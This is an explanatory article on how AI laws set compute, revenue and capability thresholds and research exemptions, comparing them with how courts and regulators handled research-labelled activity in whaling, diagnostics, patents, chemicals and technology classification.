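# Research and testing exemptions in AI regulation, and how thresholds treat work labelled research

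## What thresholds and research exemptions are

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) may require a developer to notify an authority, test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents. These duties can begin when the developer starts to train a model, offers it to customers or gives its own staff access to it. Thresholds and exemptions limit who has these duties. A threshold is a measurable line, such as an amount of computation or revenue, above which legal duties apply. An exemption excludes an activity that the law would otherwise cover, often scientific research. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, use both.

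Suppose a company trains a very large model, calls the work an experiment and never sells the result. The label does little to determine which duties the company owes. In California, on the wording of the statute, it could owe duties from the day the training run begins. In the EU, it might owe none until somebody puts the model to use, and it is still unsettled whether use by the company's own staff is enough. The answers differ because of what starts a duty, how the law measures size, and what the exemption excuses.

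### What starts a duty

A trigger is the event that makes a duty apply. The earliest one now in AI law is training itself. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model above a set amount of computation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which his successor rescinded, applied even earlier. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), it required companies to tell the government about both planned and ongoing development.

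Placing on the market comes later. In the AI Act, it means first making a system or general-purpose AI model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list downloads, cloud services, website chatbots and physical copies as the ordinary routes. The supply can be free of charge, so a company that never sells its model may still have placed it on the market.

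The AI Act also has a trigger called putting into service, which means supplying an AI system for first use, either to a deployer (whoever uses the system under its own authority) or for the provider's own use in the EU. A system is a model together with the software and interfaces that let it do something, so a model file on its own does not count as one.

The last of the usual triggers is internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model within the company, before or without public release. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Act is less explicit. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that the Act can still cover internal systems, but concedes that the point is unsettled. The Commission's guidelines partly support this view. Their examples of placing a model on the market include a company's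 internal use of it, if the company could not serve its customers without that use or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. An experimental model used to maintain the company's customer service might fit this example, but one that nobody uses after training would not. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

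### Measuring the size of a model

The usual measure is training computation, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The measure is the total over the whole training run, not the speed of a chip, which engineers state in operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that an NVIDIA A100 running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

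A developer does not have to watch the chips to know the total. For most large language models a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training computation, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments on which it trains). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. The Commission's guidelines give the same formula, with P in place of N, for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Some newer designs, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these, *UberWeb* (2026) takes N to be the number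 of active parameters.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a convenient example, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives all the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. A single A100 running at full speed would need about 200,000 weeks to do that much computation. The total is well above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and well below 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's figure is the same as the one in the rescinded executive order. The same training run could therefore bring extra duties under the AI Act but none under the two state laws.

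The formula also shows when a run crosses a threshold. With 405 billion parameters, a model reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through Meta's run. It would need about 41 trillion to reach 10^26. Developers choose N and D, so they know this before training begins. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts, and notice is due within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will cross 10^25. The deadline can therefore fall before the model is released, but the Act defines the "provider" who must give notice as someone who also places the model on the market. A company that does not intend to release its model can argue that it is not a provider. Separate rules determine which computation counts toward the total.

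The second measure is revenue. California and New York both reserve their heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to DLA Piper for California and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* for New York. Revenue shows which developers can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger because a young company with a lot of funding and few sales may train a very large model.

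Capability, meaning what a model can do, is closest to what legislators worry about and the hardest to measure. In principle, the AI Act's systemic-risk category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the category. A developer may try to rebut the presumption with evidence about its model, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the figure. But nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, so a capability threshold is of little use in a law meant to apply from the start of training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use computation mainly because it lets regulators identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly. Heim and Koessler, who favour computation thresholds, call computation a "very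 crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model's capabilities.

A threshold can have the same effect as a research exemption without being called one. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as the indicative point above which a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, counts as general-purpose. It had proposed a lower figure, but raised it because several of the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic groups and research non-profits that trained them purely for research, and it considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The higher threshold excludes those models, and will normally also exclude equally small models that companies train for profit.

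### How laws excuse research

An exemption by purpose excuses an activity because of what it is for. For example, an institute that trains a model to date layers in ice cores is exempt as long as it uses the model for nothing else. If it lends the model to a mining company to choose drilling sites, the purpose has changed and the exemption is in doubt. The AI Act has such an exemption for systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

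An exemption by stage covers everything done before a set event, usually release. For example, a start-up that spends eighteen months building software to rank job applicants is free of the law until the first customer gets access, and fully subject to it afterwards. It makes no difference that the start-up's motives were entirely commercial from the beginning. The AI Act also contains this exemption. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) notes that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, which means temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

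An exemption by actor depends on who the developer is. If an accredited university and a private company ran the same experiment on the same hardware, only the university would be exempt. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026). A university could hardly rely on this exemption to run a commercial chatbot. The California law has no such provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

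Supervised testing differs from an exemption because the developer works with a regulator's permission instead of being left alone. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority lets a developer test an unfinished system for a limited time under conditions set by the authority. A lender might test a credit-scoring system on 300 real applicants over six months, while the regulator reads the results each week and can stop the trial. The lender gets legal certainty and advice but gives up the privacy that research normally has.

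### Why the trigger often matters more

Whether a law needs a research exemption depends on what triggers its duties. If they begin at release, earlier laboratory work is already outside the law, and exempting it adds only reassurance. The AI Act has this redundancy. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when the developer places the model on the market, but it also has an exemption by stage, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* remarks that the drafters added this last exclusion "for some reason".

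If duties instead begin at training, the experiment itself is regulated, and without an exemption the researcher has the same duties as the manufacturer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as covering anyone who has trained or started to train a high-compute model. Purpose and release are not part of that test. The company in the opening example would therefore seem to be covered once its training run is large enough, whatever it calls the run.

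Under a law that applies from release, an exemption by purpose still matters in one case. Scientists sometimes put a model into service by using it day after day as an instrument. The exemption by stage no longer applies then, so only the exemption by purpose can protect them. Recital 25 of the AI Act, in the copy published by the AI Act Explorer, limits that exemption to systems built specifically for research and leaves any other system that researchers use under the ordinary rules.

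### The case for exempting research, and the case against

Recital 25 bases the exemption on the principle that the Act should respect freedom of science. Scientists who must satisfy a regulator before studying a question may choose a safer one or not do the research at all. Under the recital, research should still follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law.

A second argument is that much of the harm AI laws address comes from how people apply a model, and a model that only its makers can access cannot mislead a voter or turn down a loan application.

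Another argument for research exemptions is the cost of compliance. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) describes numerous compliance obligations that should cover a system's whole lifetime, and a university group with two doctoral students has no compliance department. This argument is persuasive for rules that apply to systems of any size, but much weaker for rules that apply only to the largest. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in computing alone and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a rental price they called optimistic. A developer that can afford this can usually afford legal advice. These costs will fall, though. The same paper cites a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold will slowly come to cover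 teams with less money.

The main objection to exemptions is that firms can use them to evade regulation. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) assumes that regulated firms tend to minimise their costs, and borrows the word "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without clearly breaking it. It places manoeuvres around the AI Act's scope in the first tier of its classification. Research is an attractive label for such manoeuvres because EU law has no harmonised definition of scientific research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* links this gap to regulatory arbitrage (arranging one's affairs to fall under the lightest rule) and, if authorities read the exemption too strictly, to obstacles for honest collaboration between universities and firms. Calling a training run research does not change what the model can do, so the label is much easier to manipulate than the amount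 of computation used. As Heim and Koessler argue, a developer who trains with less computation generally gets a less capable model.

The other objection is that harm can occur before release, which weakens the argument from exposure. Thieves can steal a model from a laboratory, and staff can misuse it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, and that a company may keep a model to itself permanently, in which case an exemption that lasts until release never ends. He also describes companies using their most capable models to help build the next ones, which may require giving a model access to computing clusters, source code and even the company's safety controls. A model with that kind of access could do far more damage than a public chatbot that can only return text, although the chatbot has millions more users. Exposure therefore depends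 on which systems a model can access as well as on who can use it, but an exemption by stage accounts only for who can use it.

None of this rules out some relief for research. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing crude measures with light duties and keeping heavier duties for cases where there is better evidence of risk. For research above a threshold, that would mean requiring the experimenter to file a short notice and store the model securely, with the full obligations applying only once the model does something outside the experiment. An exemption that removes even the notice is harder to defend for the largest runs, because the authority would have no way of knowing that the experiment existed.

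## How courts and regulators treated activities labelled research before AI laws

Other laws exempted research long before AI laws did, and people who wanted the exemption applied the label broadly. Courts and regulators mostly classified an activity by its features rather than by what its operator called it, a principle known as substance over label. They disagreed about which features count. An international court compared a whaling programme's design with its scientific aims, and an American regulator looked at how companies sold their test kits. American judges asked whether an experiment served a university's business. The EU limited its exemption for chemical research by the weight of the substance.

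### Whaling under research permits

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets a government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and it exempts whaling under a valid permit from the treaty's other rules. This purpose-based exemption mattered much more after 1982, when the International Whaling Commission, which runs the treaty, set the catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme called JARPA in the 1987–88 season. Over 18 years, JARPA's ships killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales.

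A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Its annual target was 850 minke whales, plus or minus 10 per cent, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. In its last years, JARPA had aimed for 400 minkes and no fin whales or humpbacks. Japan said it needed the increase because JARPA II had more ambitious aims, chiefly to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and model how whale species compete for food. Australia sued in 2010, calling the research a guise for commercial whaling. The International Court of Justice's judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), remains an unusually detailed judicial examination of a research label.

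Japan argued that the government issuing a permit is best placed to evaluate the science behind it. The Court agreed that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions, but held that the government's perception alone could not determine the purpose of the killing. Late in the hearings, Japan accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable.

The judges then split the treaty's phrase into two questions: whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether the killing was for the purposes of that research. On the first question, they declined to define science. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and a rule that researchers may kill whales only when no other method will do. The Court thought these criteria described well-conceived research but did not settle what the treaty's words meant. JARPA II easily passed this first test because scientific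 staff were systematically collecting and analysing data for aims that the whaling commission's guidelines recognised.

In the second, harder step, the Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It did not judge how important the aims were or whether a better design existed. It looked at the decision to use lethal methods, the target catch, how the planners set that target, and whether the ships met it. It also looked at the programme's time frame, scientific output and cooperation with related projects.

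Australia had also offered evidence of motive. In 1983 a Japanese official had described the government's goal as "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which people prized as sashimi. The judges used the 2012 remark only to reject an argument that the choice of species showed a scientific purpose. They reasoned that a state often has several goals for one policy, so a programme can still be research when officials have other goals for it. But those other goals could not justify killing more whales, because the research aims alone had to justify the whole programme. The treaty allows permit holders to sell the meat, and a state could use the proceeds to fund research, but it could not raise funds by killing more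 whales than the research reasonably needed.

This approach spared the Court from having to decide what a government secretly wanted. It could work from Japan's research plan and compare it with what the ships did:

| Species | Annual target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, give or take 10 per cent | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50, after a two-year trial with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
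| Humpback whale | 50, after the same trial period with a target of zero | None |

Japan attributed the low minke catches to a fire on its main ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists, and said it had spared the humpbacks at the request of the whaling commission's chair. The Court found it plausible that sabotage had contributed, but noted that catches had already fallen to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan's failure to change its targets or aims hurt its case more. Its model of competition between species supposedly required killing whales from all three species, yet it kept relying on the model while catching almost only minkes. Japan also told the judges that smaller catches could still give useful results if the research took longer or accepted less accuracy, which was scientifically reasonable but undermined the case for a target of 850 minkes.

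Japan's plan stated that detecting a given change in the age at which whales mature would take at least 131 whales of each of the larger species every year, but it set the catch target at 50 without explaining the difference. Japan's own expert witness called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived", partly because the ships could handle only the smaller fin whales, which ruled out a random sample. For minke whales, the planners had chosen statistical settings that repeatedly produced a figure of about 850, mostly without giving reasons. The Court said this supported Australia's suspicion that the total had been chosen first and the science fitted to it.

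The judges accepted that lethal methods were not unreasonable in themselves, because researchers cannot examine a whale's stomach contents without killing it. But when a judge asked how Japan had studied the alternatives before setting its catch numbers, Japan could point only to a one-page summary of a disagreement among scientists in 1997 and an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme. According to the 2007 paper, lethal methods were more desirable because they could recover the cost of the research. About 3,600 minke whales had died under JARPA II by then, but Japan cited only two peer-reviewed papers as results, one using data from seven whales and the other from two. Neither paper addressed the programme's stated aims.

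The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside the exemption. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to grant no more under JARPA II. The ruling did not forbid research whaling in general. The Court did not need to find that JARPA II was commercial, because it read the treaty as applying the ordinary prohibitions to all whaling that fails to qualify as research, except aboriginal subsistence hunting.

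The four dissenters were Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf. Owada objected that judges are not qualified to assess the design of a scientific programme, and that the treaty left this mainly to the government granting the permit. He thought the Court should have presumed good faith and required Australia to produce hard evidence against it. Abraham thought that "for purposes of" unavoidably refers to what a state is trying to achieve, and that the majority had acted as a scientific committee. He would have asked only whether the means were manifestly out of proportion to the aims. Bennouna doubted that a series of concerns could justify a finding that the programme was not for research, and he thought the Court had to address whether it was commercial.

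The objection about burden of proof is serious. The majority admitted that a lack of transparency does not necessarily mean a lack of scientific justification, and much of its reasoning rests on Japan's failure to give explanations. Under Owada's approach, though, a government could strengthen its position by writing down as little as possible. Some of the most damaging evidence also required no scientific judgment, because the figure of 131 came from Japan's own planners and the judges only had to compare it with the lower figure of 50.

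### Test kits sold for research use only

In American law on diagnostics, the research label has a direct legal effect. An in vitro diagnostic is a reagent, instrument or system for examining specimens from the human body, such as a kit that measures a protein in blood. A company selling one for patient care generally has to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), meet manufacturing standards and report adverse events. Many products also need FDA clearance or approval before sale. A federal rule exempts a product from most of these requirements while it is in the laboratory research phase. The company must not represent the product as an effective diagnostic, and all labelling must carry the warning "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures."

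The exemption therefore depends mainly on a product's stage of development. Products being tested before full commercial marketing, for example by comparison with an established test, need a different warning, "for investigational use only". The FDA also accepts the research label on some finished tools that will never become diagnostics, such as reagents that scientists use to look for a gene linked to a disease, provided the manufacturer does not intend the results for clinical use.

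The research-only label tempted companies because it cost little to use. Malone's *A New Chapter in FDA Regulation* reports that many clinical laboratories built their own patient tests from research-only products, a practice the FDA had long condemned. The agency worried that doctors would treat patients on the basis of tests whose accuracy nobody had established. It responded with *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013), guidance telling manufacturers that the label alone does not exempt a product from any requirement.

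The FDA decides based on the manufacturer's "objective intent", which it infers from the manufacturer's statements and the circumstances in which it distributes the product. Obvious evidence includes advertisements that suggest a clinical use, and suggestions that laboratories could validate the product themselves and then offer it to patients. The guidance also gives the example of a company that makes only research-only products but sends its sales staff on routine calls to clinical laboratories that do no research. Helping such a laboratory validate a clinical test also counts against the manufacturer, but general repairs do not, nor do instructions on mixing proportions and incubation times for a product used purely in laboratory research.

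In one example from FDA guidance, a company that has been selling an ingredient for clinical tests under another regulatory category relabels it as research-only but keeps advertising it to the same laboratories. The FDA considers the new label probably inconsistent with the company's real intention, because only the label has changed. A product with the wrong label may count as misbranded and adulterated under federal law, which exposes the manufacturer to enforcement. The guidance is not binding, but it indicates how the agency interprets binding rules.

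The hardest question was how to treat a seller whose own statements were proper but whose customers ignored the research-only label. Diagnostics firms complained that the FDA's draft, *Commercially Distributed In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2011), seemed to make them police the laboratories that bought their products. The final version dropped that language, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green noted. In August 2013, a member of Congress had introduced a bill to limit the FDA's power to stop sales to customers known to be using research products in other ways, according to RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

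The final text concentrates on what the manufacturer does. A programme in which customers certify that they will respect the label is one factor to weigh, but it does not relieve the manufacturer of responsibility for its own conduct. This is fairer to sellers, who cannot watch every laboratory, but a company whose catalogue and sales staff do not promote clinical use may keep its research label even if a large part of its product is used in patient care.

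### Patented inventions in university and drug research

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or using an invention, even in a laboratory. American judges long ago created a narrow defence for experimental use, without any statute behind it. A dispute over laser equipment at Duke University raised the question of whether that defence protected universities. John Madey directed Duke's free electron laser laboratory for almost a decade from 1989 and owned patents covering some of its equipment. After he and Duke fell out and he left, the university kept using the equipment, and he sued.

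The trial court accepted Duke's defence, relying heavily on the university's non-profit, academic character, and expected Madey to show that the use had not been solely academic or experimental. On appeal, the Federal Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). It held that Duke could not use the defence if the research furthered the university's legitimate business, whether or not anyone hoped to make money. UNCTAD's *Madey v. Duke University, 307 F.3d 1351 (Fed. Cir. 2002)* (2020), a case summary from the UN's trade and development body, reports that only acts "solely for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry" remained exempt.

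The appeals court counted educating students and attracting faculty and research grants as part of a university's business. On that definition, it is hard to think of a university experiment that would qualify for the exemption. The court sent the case back for further proceedings without holding that Duke had infringed the patents, but its decision removed most of the protection that universities thought they had.

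Saunders (2003) argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that the court was wrong to portray university research as driven by a business interest in prestige, students and grants. He also objected that the decision oversimplified the defence by making it depend on status. The criticism is fair, because the appeals court held that being a university did not entitle Duke to the defence, yet its test comes close to denying Duke the defence for being one. A hobbyist who repeated the same experiment out of curiosity might still be exempt. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Duke's appeal in 2003.

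Two years later the Supreme Court read a different exemption much more generously. In 1984 Congress had created a safe harbour for uses of a patented invention "reasonably related" to developing and submitting information under federal drug law. It was best known for letting generic drug makers run their tests before a patent expired. *Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences* (2005) concerned work at a much earlier stage of drug development. Merck, the German drug company, had paid the Scripps Research Institute in California to study peptides (short chains of amino acids) that could stop new blood vessels from growing and so perhaps starve tumours. Integra owned patents on such peptides, and a jury awarded it $15 million. The Federal Circuit upheld the finding of infringement, reasoning that the safe harbour did not cover a general search for new drug candidates.

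The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. It held that the safe harbour can cover experiments long before human trials, including experiments on compounds that fail and results that the company never sends to the FDA. Because drug experiments often fail, a rule that protected only successful ones would have been useless to a scientist deciding whether to run one. The Court asked whether the researcher had a reasonable basis for believing that the compound might produce a particular effect through a particular biological process, and whether the work, if successful, would be appropriate to include in a submission to the FDA. The safe harbour did not cover basic research on a compound with no particular drug in view and no reasonable expectation of the desired effect.

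Under the two decisions, research paid for by a drug company could be exempt because it was heading towards a product, while a university physics laboratory could not rely on the older defence even if its work led to no product. This runs against the usual intuition about research exemptions, but it follows from the purpose of each one. Congress wanted new medicines to reach the regulator without delay, so a commercial goal was no objection. The older, judge-made defence had always been an exception for people with no practical stake in the invention, and the Federal Circuit decided that a modern university has such a stake.

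### Chemical research below and above one tonne

REACH, the EU chemicals regulation adopted in 2006, avoids most of these arguments about motive. Its basic rule requires companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties and safe use. REACH has separate rules for two kinds of research.

Article 3 defines scientific research and development as "any scientific experimentation, analysis or chemical research" carried out under controlled conditions in a volume below one tonne a year. The definition does not depend on who does the work, whether they hope to profit, or whether the work is novel or published, so a chemical company's laboratory qualifies on the same terms as a university's. The definition applies only in chemicals law, but the EU has no general definition of scientific research,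 so this one is an obvious candidate for anyone interpreting the AI Act.

The exemption covers only quantities below one tonne, which do not need registration anyway, so it matters mainly for REACH's other rules. REACH forbids the use of certain very hazardous substances without an authorisation, and restricts others, whatever the quantity. Scientific research is exempt from both sets of rules, so a toxicologist can work with a few grams of a substance that a factory could not use without permission. The exemption therefore depends heavily on the requirement that research take place under "controlled conditions", a term the regulation does not define.

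Companies often need far more than a tonne of a substance to find out whether a product is viable. Suppose a manufacturer has invented a coating and wants to run 40 tonnes through a pilot plant to see whether it can make the coating reliably and whether customers can apply it. Under REACH, this counts as product and process orientated research and development, which is exempt from registration for five years. The exemption has no fixed quantity limit, but the company may make or import only as much as the research requires.

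In exchange, the company must notify the agency of its identity, the substance, the amount it expects to make and the customers who will receive it. The agency can require that only those customers' staff handle the substance, under reasonably controlled conditions, and that leftovers be returned for disposal. The substance must not reach the general public at any time. The company can ask for up to five more years, or ten for medicines and for substances it does not place on the market, if its research programme justifies the extension. The exemption from registration does not automatically extend to the rules on hazardous substances. For those rules, the regulation specifies case by case whether product research is exempt and up to what quantity.

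### Comparing the tests

The four regimes use five kinds of test between them, and most of the regimes combine more than one.

| What the test examines | Where it appears | What it catches | What it misses | Proof it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The FDA's objective intent; the drug safe harbour in *Merck* | A seller that promotes a research product for patients; experiments with no link to a possible drug submission | A discreet seller whose customers ignore the label | Advertising, sales visits and technical support; for drugs, the scientific reason for trying the compound |
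| Design | *Whaling in the Antarctic* | Work that is larger than its aims require, or that carries on unchanged when the plan fails | Harmful work with a well-designed plan | Research plans, sample calculations, results and expert witnesses |
| Scale | REACH's limit of one tonne a year | Any large activity, however sincere | Small amounts of something very dangerous | Quantity records |
| Setting | REACH's controlled conditions and customer lists | A substance that leaves the hands of trained staff | Pointless or purely commercial work behind closed doors | Site inspections and delivery records |
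| Commercial interest | *Madey* | Research that serves an institution's business, including its teaching | Risky experiments by amateurs | Little more than a description of what the institution does |

Applying each test to the other case's facts shows how much the choice of test matters. Duke's laser research would probably have passed the whaling test, since a university's wish for grants and prestige does not make an experiment unreasonable for its scientific aims. JARPA II would very likely have failed the *Madey* test, even with perfect statistics, because the institute that ran it was plainly conducting its ordinary business. A one-tonne limit would have settled the whaling case immediately, as an adult minke weighs between 8 and 10 tons, but it would also have excluded every honest study that needed even one dead whale.

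Scale is the easiest of the five to apply in advance. A company can work out before it starts whether it will stay below a tonne, and an inspector can check the figure without assessing the chemistry. The whaling test needed years of evidence. Australia sued in the fifth year of JARPA II and got its judgment almost four years later. Several of the most persuasive facts, such as the shrinking catches and the lack of published papers, arose only after Japan had issued the first permits. Such a test is better suited to harm that accumulates slowly than to harm that a single experiment could cause.

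How easily a research claim can be checked also depends on who has to produce the evidence. The research label requires no advance filing, so the FDA has to infer a manufacturer's intentions from sales visits and brochures. Japan had to send its research plan to the whaling commission's scientific committee before it issued permits, and the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to three that it had met this duty. The plan contained the targets, the calculations and the figure of 131 whales, and Australia could hardly have won without it. REACH's notification for product research puts similar information on file, including the expected quantity and the customers' names, so the agency can compare what a company announced with what it did.

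## Classifying a changing technology by what it does

Communications technology changed faster than whaling, test kits and chemical trials, which stayed much the same while lawyers argued over them. Legislators wrote categories to fit existing machines, engineers then built different ones, and a court or agency had to decide whether the new service belonged in the old category. One common method is classification by function, which assigns a technology to a legal category by what it does for its users, whatever its internal design. American judges used this method to rule against a television service designed to get around copyright law, but it produced opposite answers about broadband for more than twenty years.

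### One antenna for each subscriber

Aereo, an American start-up, charged a monthly fee to let people watch broadcast television over the internet, almost live. It had no licence from the companies that owned the rights to the programmes. It kept thousands of antennas, each about the size of a dime, in a central warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme, a server reserved one antenna for that person alone and tuned it to the right channel. Other equipment converted the signal into data and saved it in that subscriber's own folder. A few seconds later the system began to stream from the saved copy. If two neighbours watched the same match, Aereo used two antennas, made two copies and sent two streams.

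Aereo used this arrangement because of the Copyright Act of 1976, which gives copyright owners the exclusive right to perform their works publicly, including by transmitting them "to the public". Aereo argued that each of its streams could reach only one person and was therefore private. A federal appeals court agreed, relying on its own earlier decisions. Judge Denny Chin dissented, calling the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance" built to avoid the Act.

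In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three for the broadcasters. Justice Breyer's majority opinion began with the history of cable television. In 1968 and 1974 the Court had held that early cable companies, which put up antennas and ran wires to people's homes, did not "perform" the programmes they carried. It saw them as viewers with better equipment. Congress rewrote the law in 1976, largely to overturn those two decisions, and created a compulsory licence under which cable companies pay set fees to retransmit broadcasts.

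Breyer conceded that the Act does not clearly distinguish a company that performs a work from one that merely supplies equipment. He resolved this by comparing Aereo with the cable companies Congress had in mind in 1976. Like them, Aereo sold access to broadcasts, used its own equipment outside its customers' homes, and carried whatever the stations put out. Aereo's best argument was that its system did nothing until a subscriber clicked, whereas a cable signal flows constantly. Breyer answered that cable customers had also chosen their programmes, by turning a knob, and that neither the subscriber nor the broadcaster could see the difference.

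Breyer treated the tiny antennas the same way. A viewer has no reason to care whether the picture comes from one large antenna or a small private one. If Aereo's argument were right, ordinary cable companies could install similar equipment, stop paying, and keep selling the same service. He also found some support in the text. A person can send one message to several friends in separate, identical emails, and the Act expressly covers audiences who receive a performance "at different times".

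The point about cable companies is the best argument for classifying by function. If a company's legal duties depend on the internal design of its system, the company can change those duties by changing the design, as Aereo did at considerable expense.

Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the majority had no rule. According to JD Supra, he described its reasoning as "guilt by resemblance", in which Aereo performs because Congress wanted to cover cable systems and Aereo looks much like one. Scalia would instead have asked who chooses the content. A copy shop is not directly liable when a customer photocopies a protected picture, because the customer selects it and presses the button, whereas a video-on-demand service is directly liable because it picks the films. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, and concluded that the subscribers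 did the performing.

Scalia shared the majority's feeling that the law ought not to allow what Aereo was doing, and pointed out that the broadcasters had other claims still to be decided, including one about the copies. If those failed, he thought Congress should close the loophole. His main worry was that a "looks-like-cable-TV" standard would confuse people for years. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Uses The Bizarre 'Looks Like A Cable Duck' Test* (2014) made the same complaint from the technology industry's side.

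The majority tried to limit the decision's reach, saying that it did not settle the position of cloud storage, where customers mostly play back material they already lawfully have. In Breyer's example, a valet who returns cars to their drivers does not supply cars to the public, while a dealership does. This helps a storage company somewhat, but an engineer planning a service halfway between storage and television still cannot tell from the opinion how many similarities to television would be too many.

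Later events suggest that Scalia had a point. Aereo had been held liable because it resembled a cable company, so it argued that it should be able to pay for the compulsory licence as cable companies do. The Copyright Office disagreed, a federal trial judge ruled against Aereo in October 2014, and the company filed for bankruptcy the following month.

### Uber, Airbnb and control

EU law gives special protection to an "information society service", which is a service normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the customer's individual request. Member states may restrict such a service from another EU country only under strict conditions. Uber and Airbnb both claimed this status, arguing that they only connected people who wanted to do business with each other.

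A Barcelona taxi drivers' association sued Uber in 2014 because neither the company nor its non-professional drivers had taxi licences. In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle a different service from driving the passenger. If Uber had only connected them, its service would have been classed separately from transport. But Uber also selected the drivers and gave them an app without which they would not have offered rides and passengers would not have used their services. The Court also found that Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver a share, and could exclude drivers for poor conduct. The Court treated the app as part of an overall service whose main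 component was transport, which left member states free to regulate it.

Two years later Airbnb won on a similar argument. A French tourism association had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the licence that French law required. In its press release, *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent’s professional licence* (2019), the Court explained that the platform mainly offered a tool for presenting and finding places to rent. Hosts and guests had many other ways to meet, some of them long established, and nothing in the file showed that Airbnb set or capped rents. France also could not enforce the law against Airbnb because it had not notified the European Commission of it.

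| Fact | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Set at least the maximum fare | Suggested a rent, but the host decided |
| Need for the platform | Drivers would not have offered the rides without it | Hosts and guests had many other channels |
| Selection of suppliers | Selected drivers | Did not select hosts or homes, in the Court's view |
| Payment | Collected the fare and paid the driver a share, which counted as control | Collected rent for hosts, which counted as an ancillary service |

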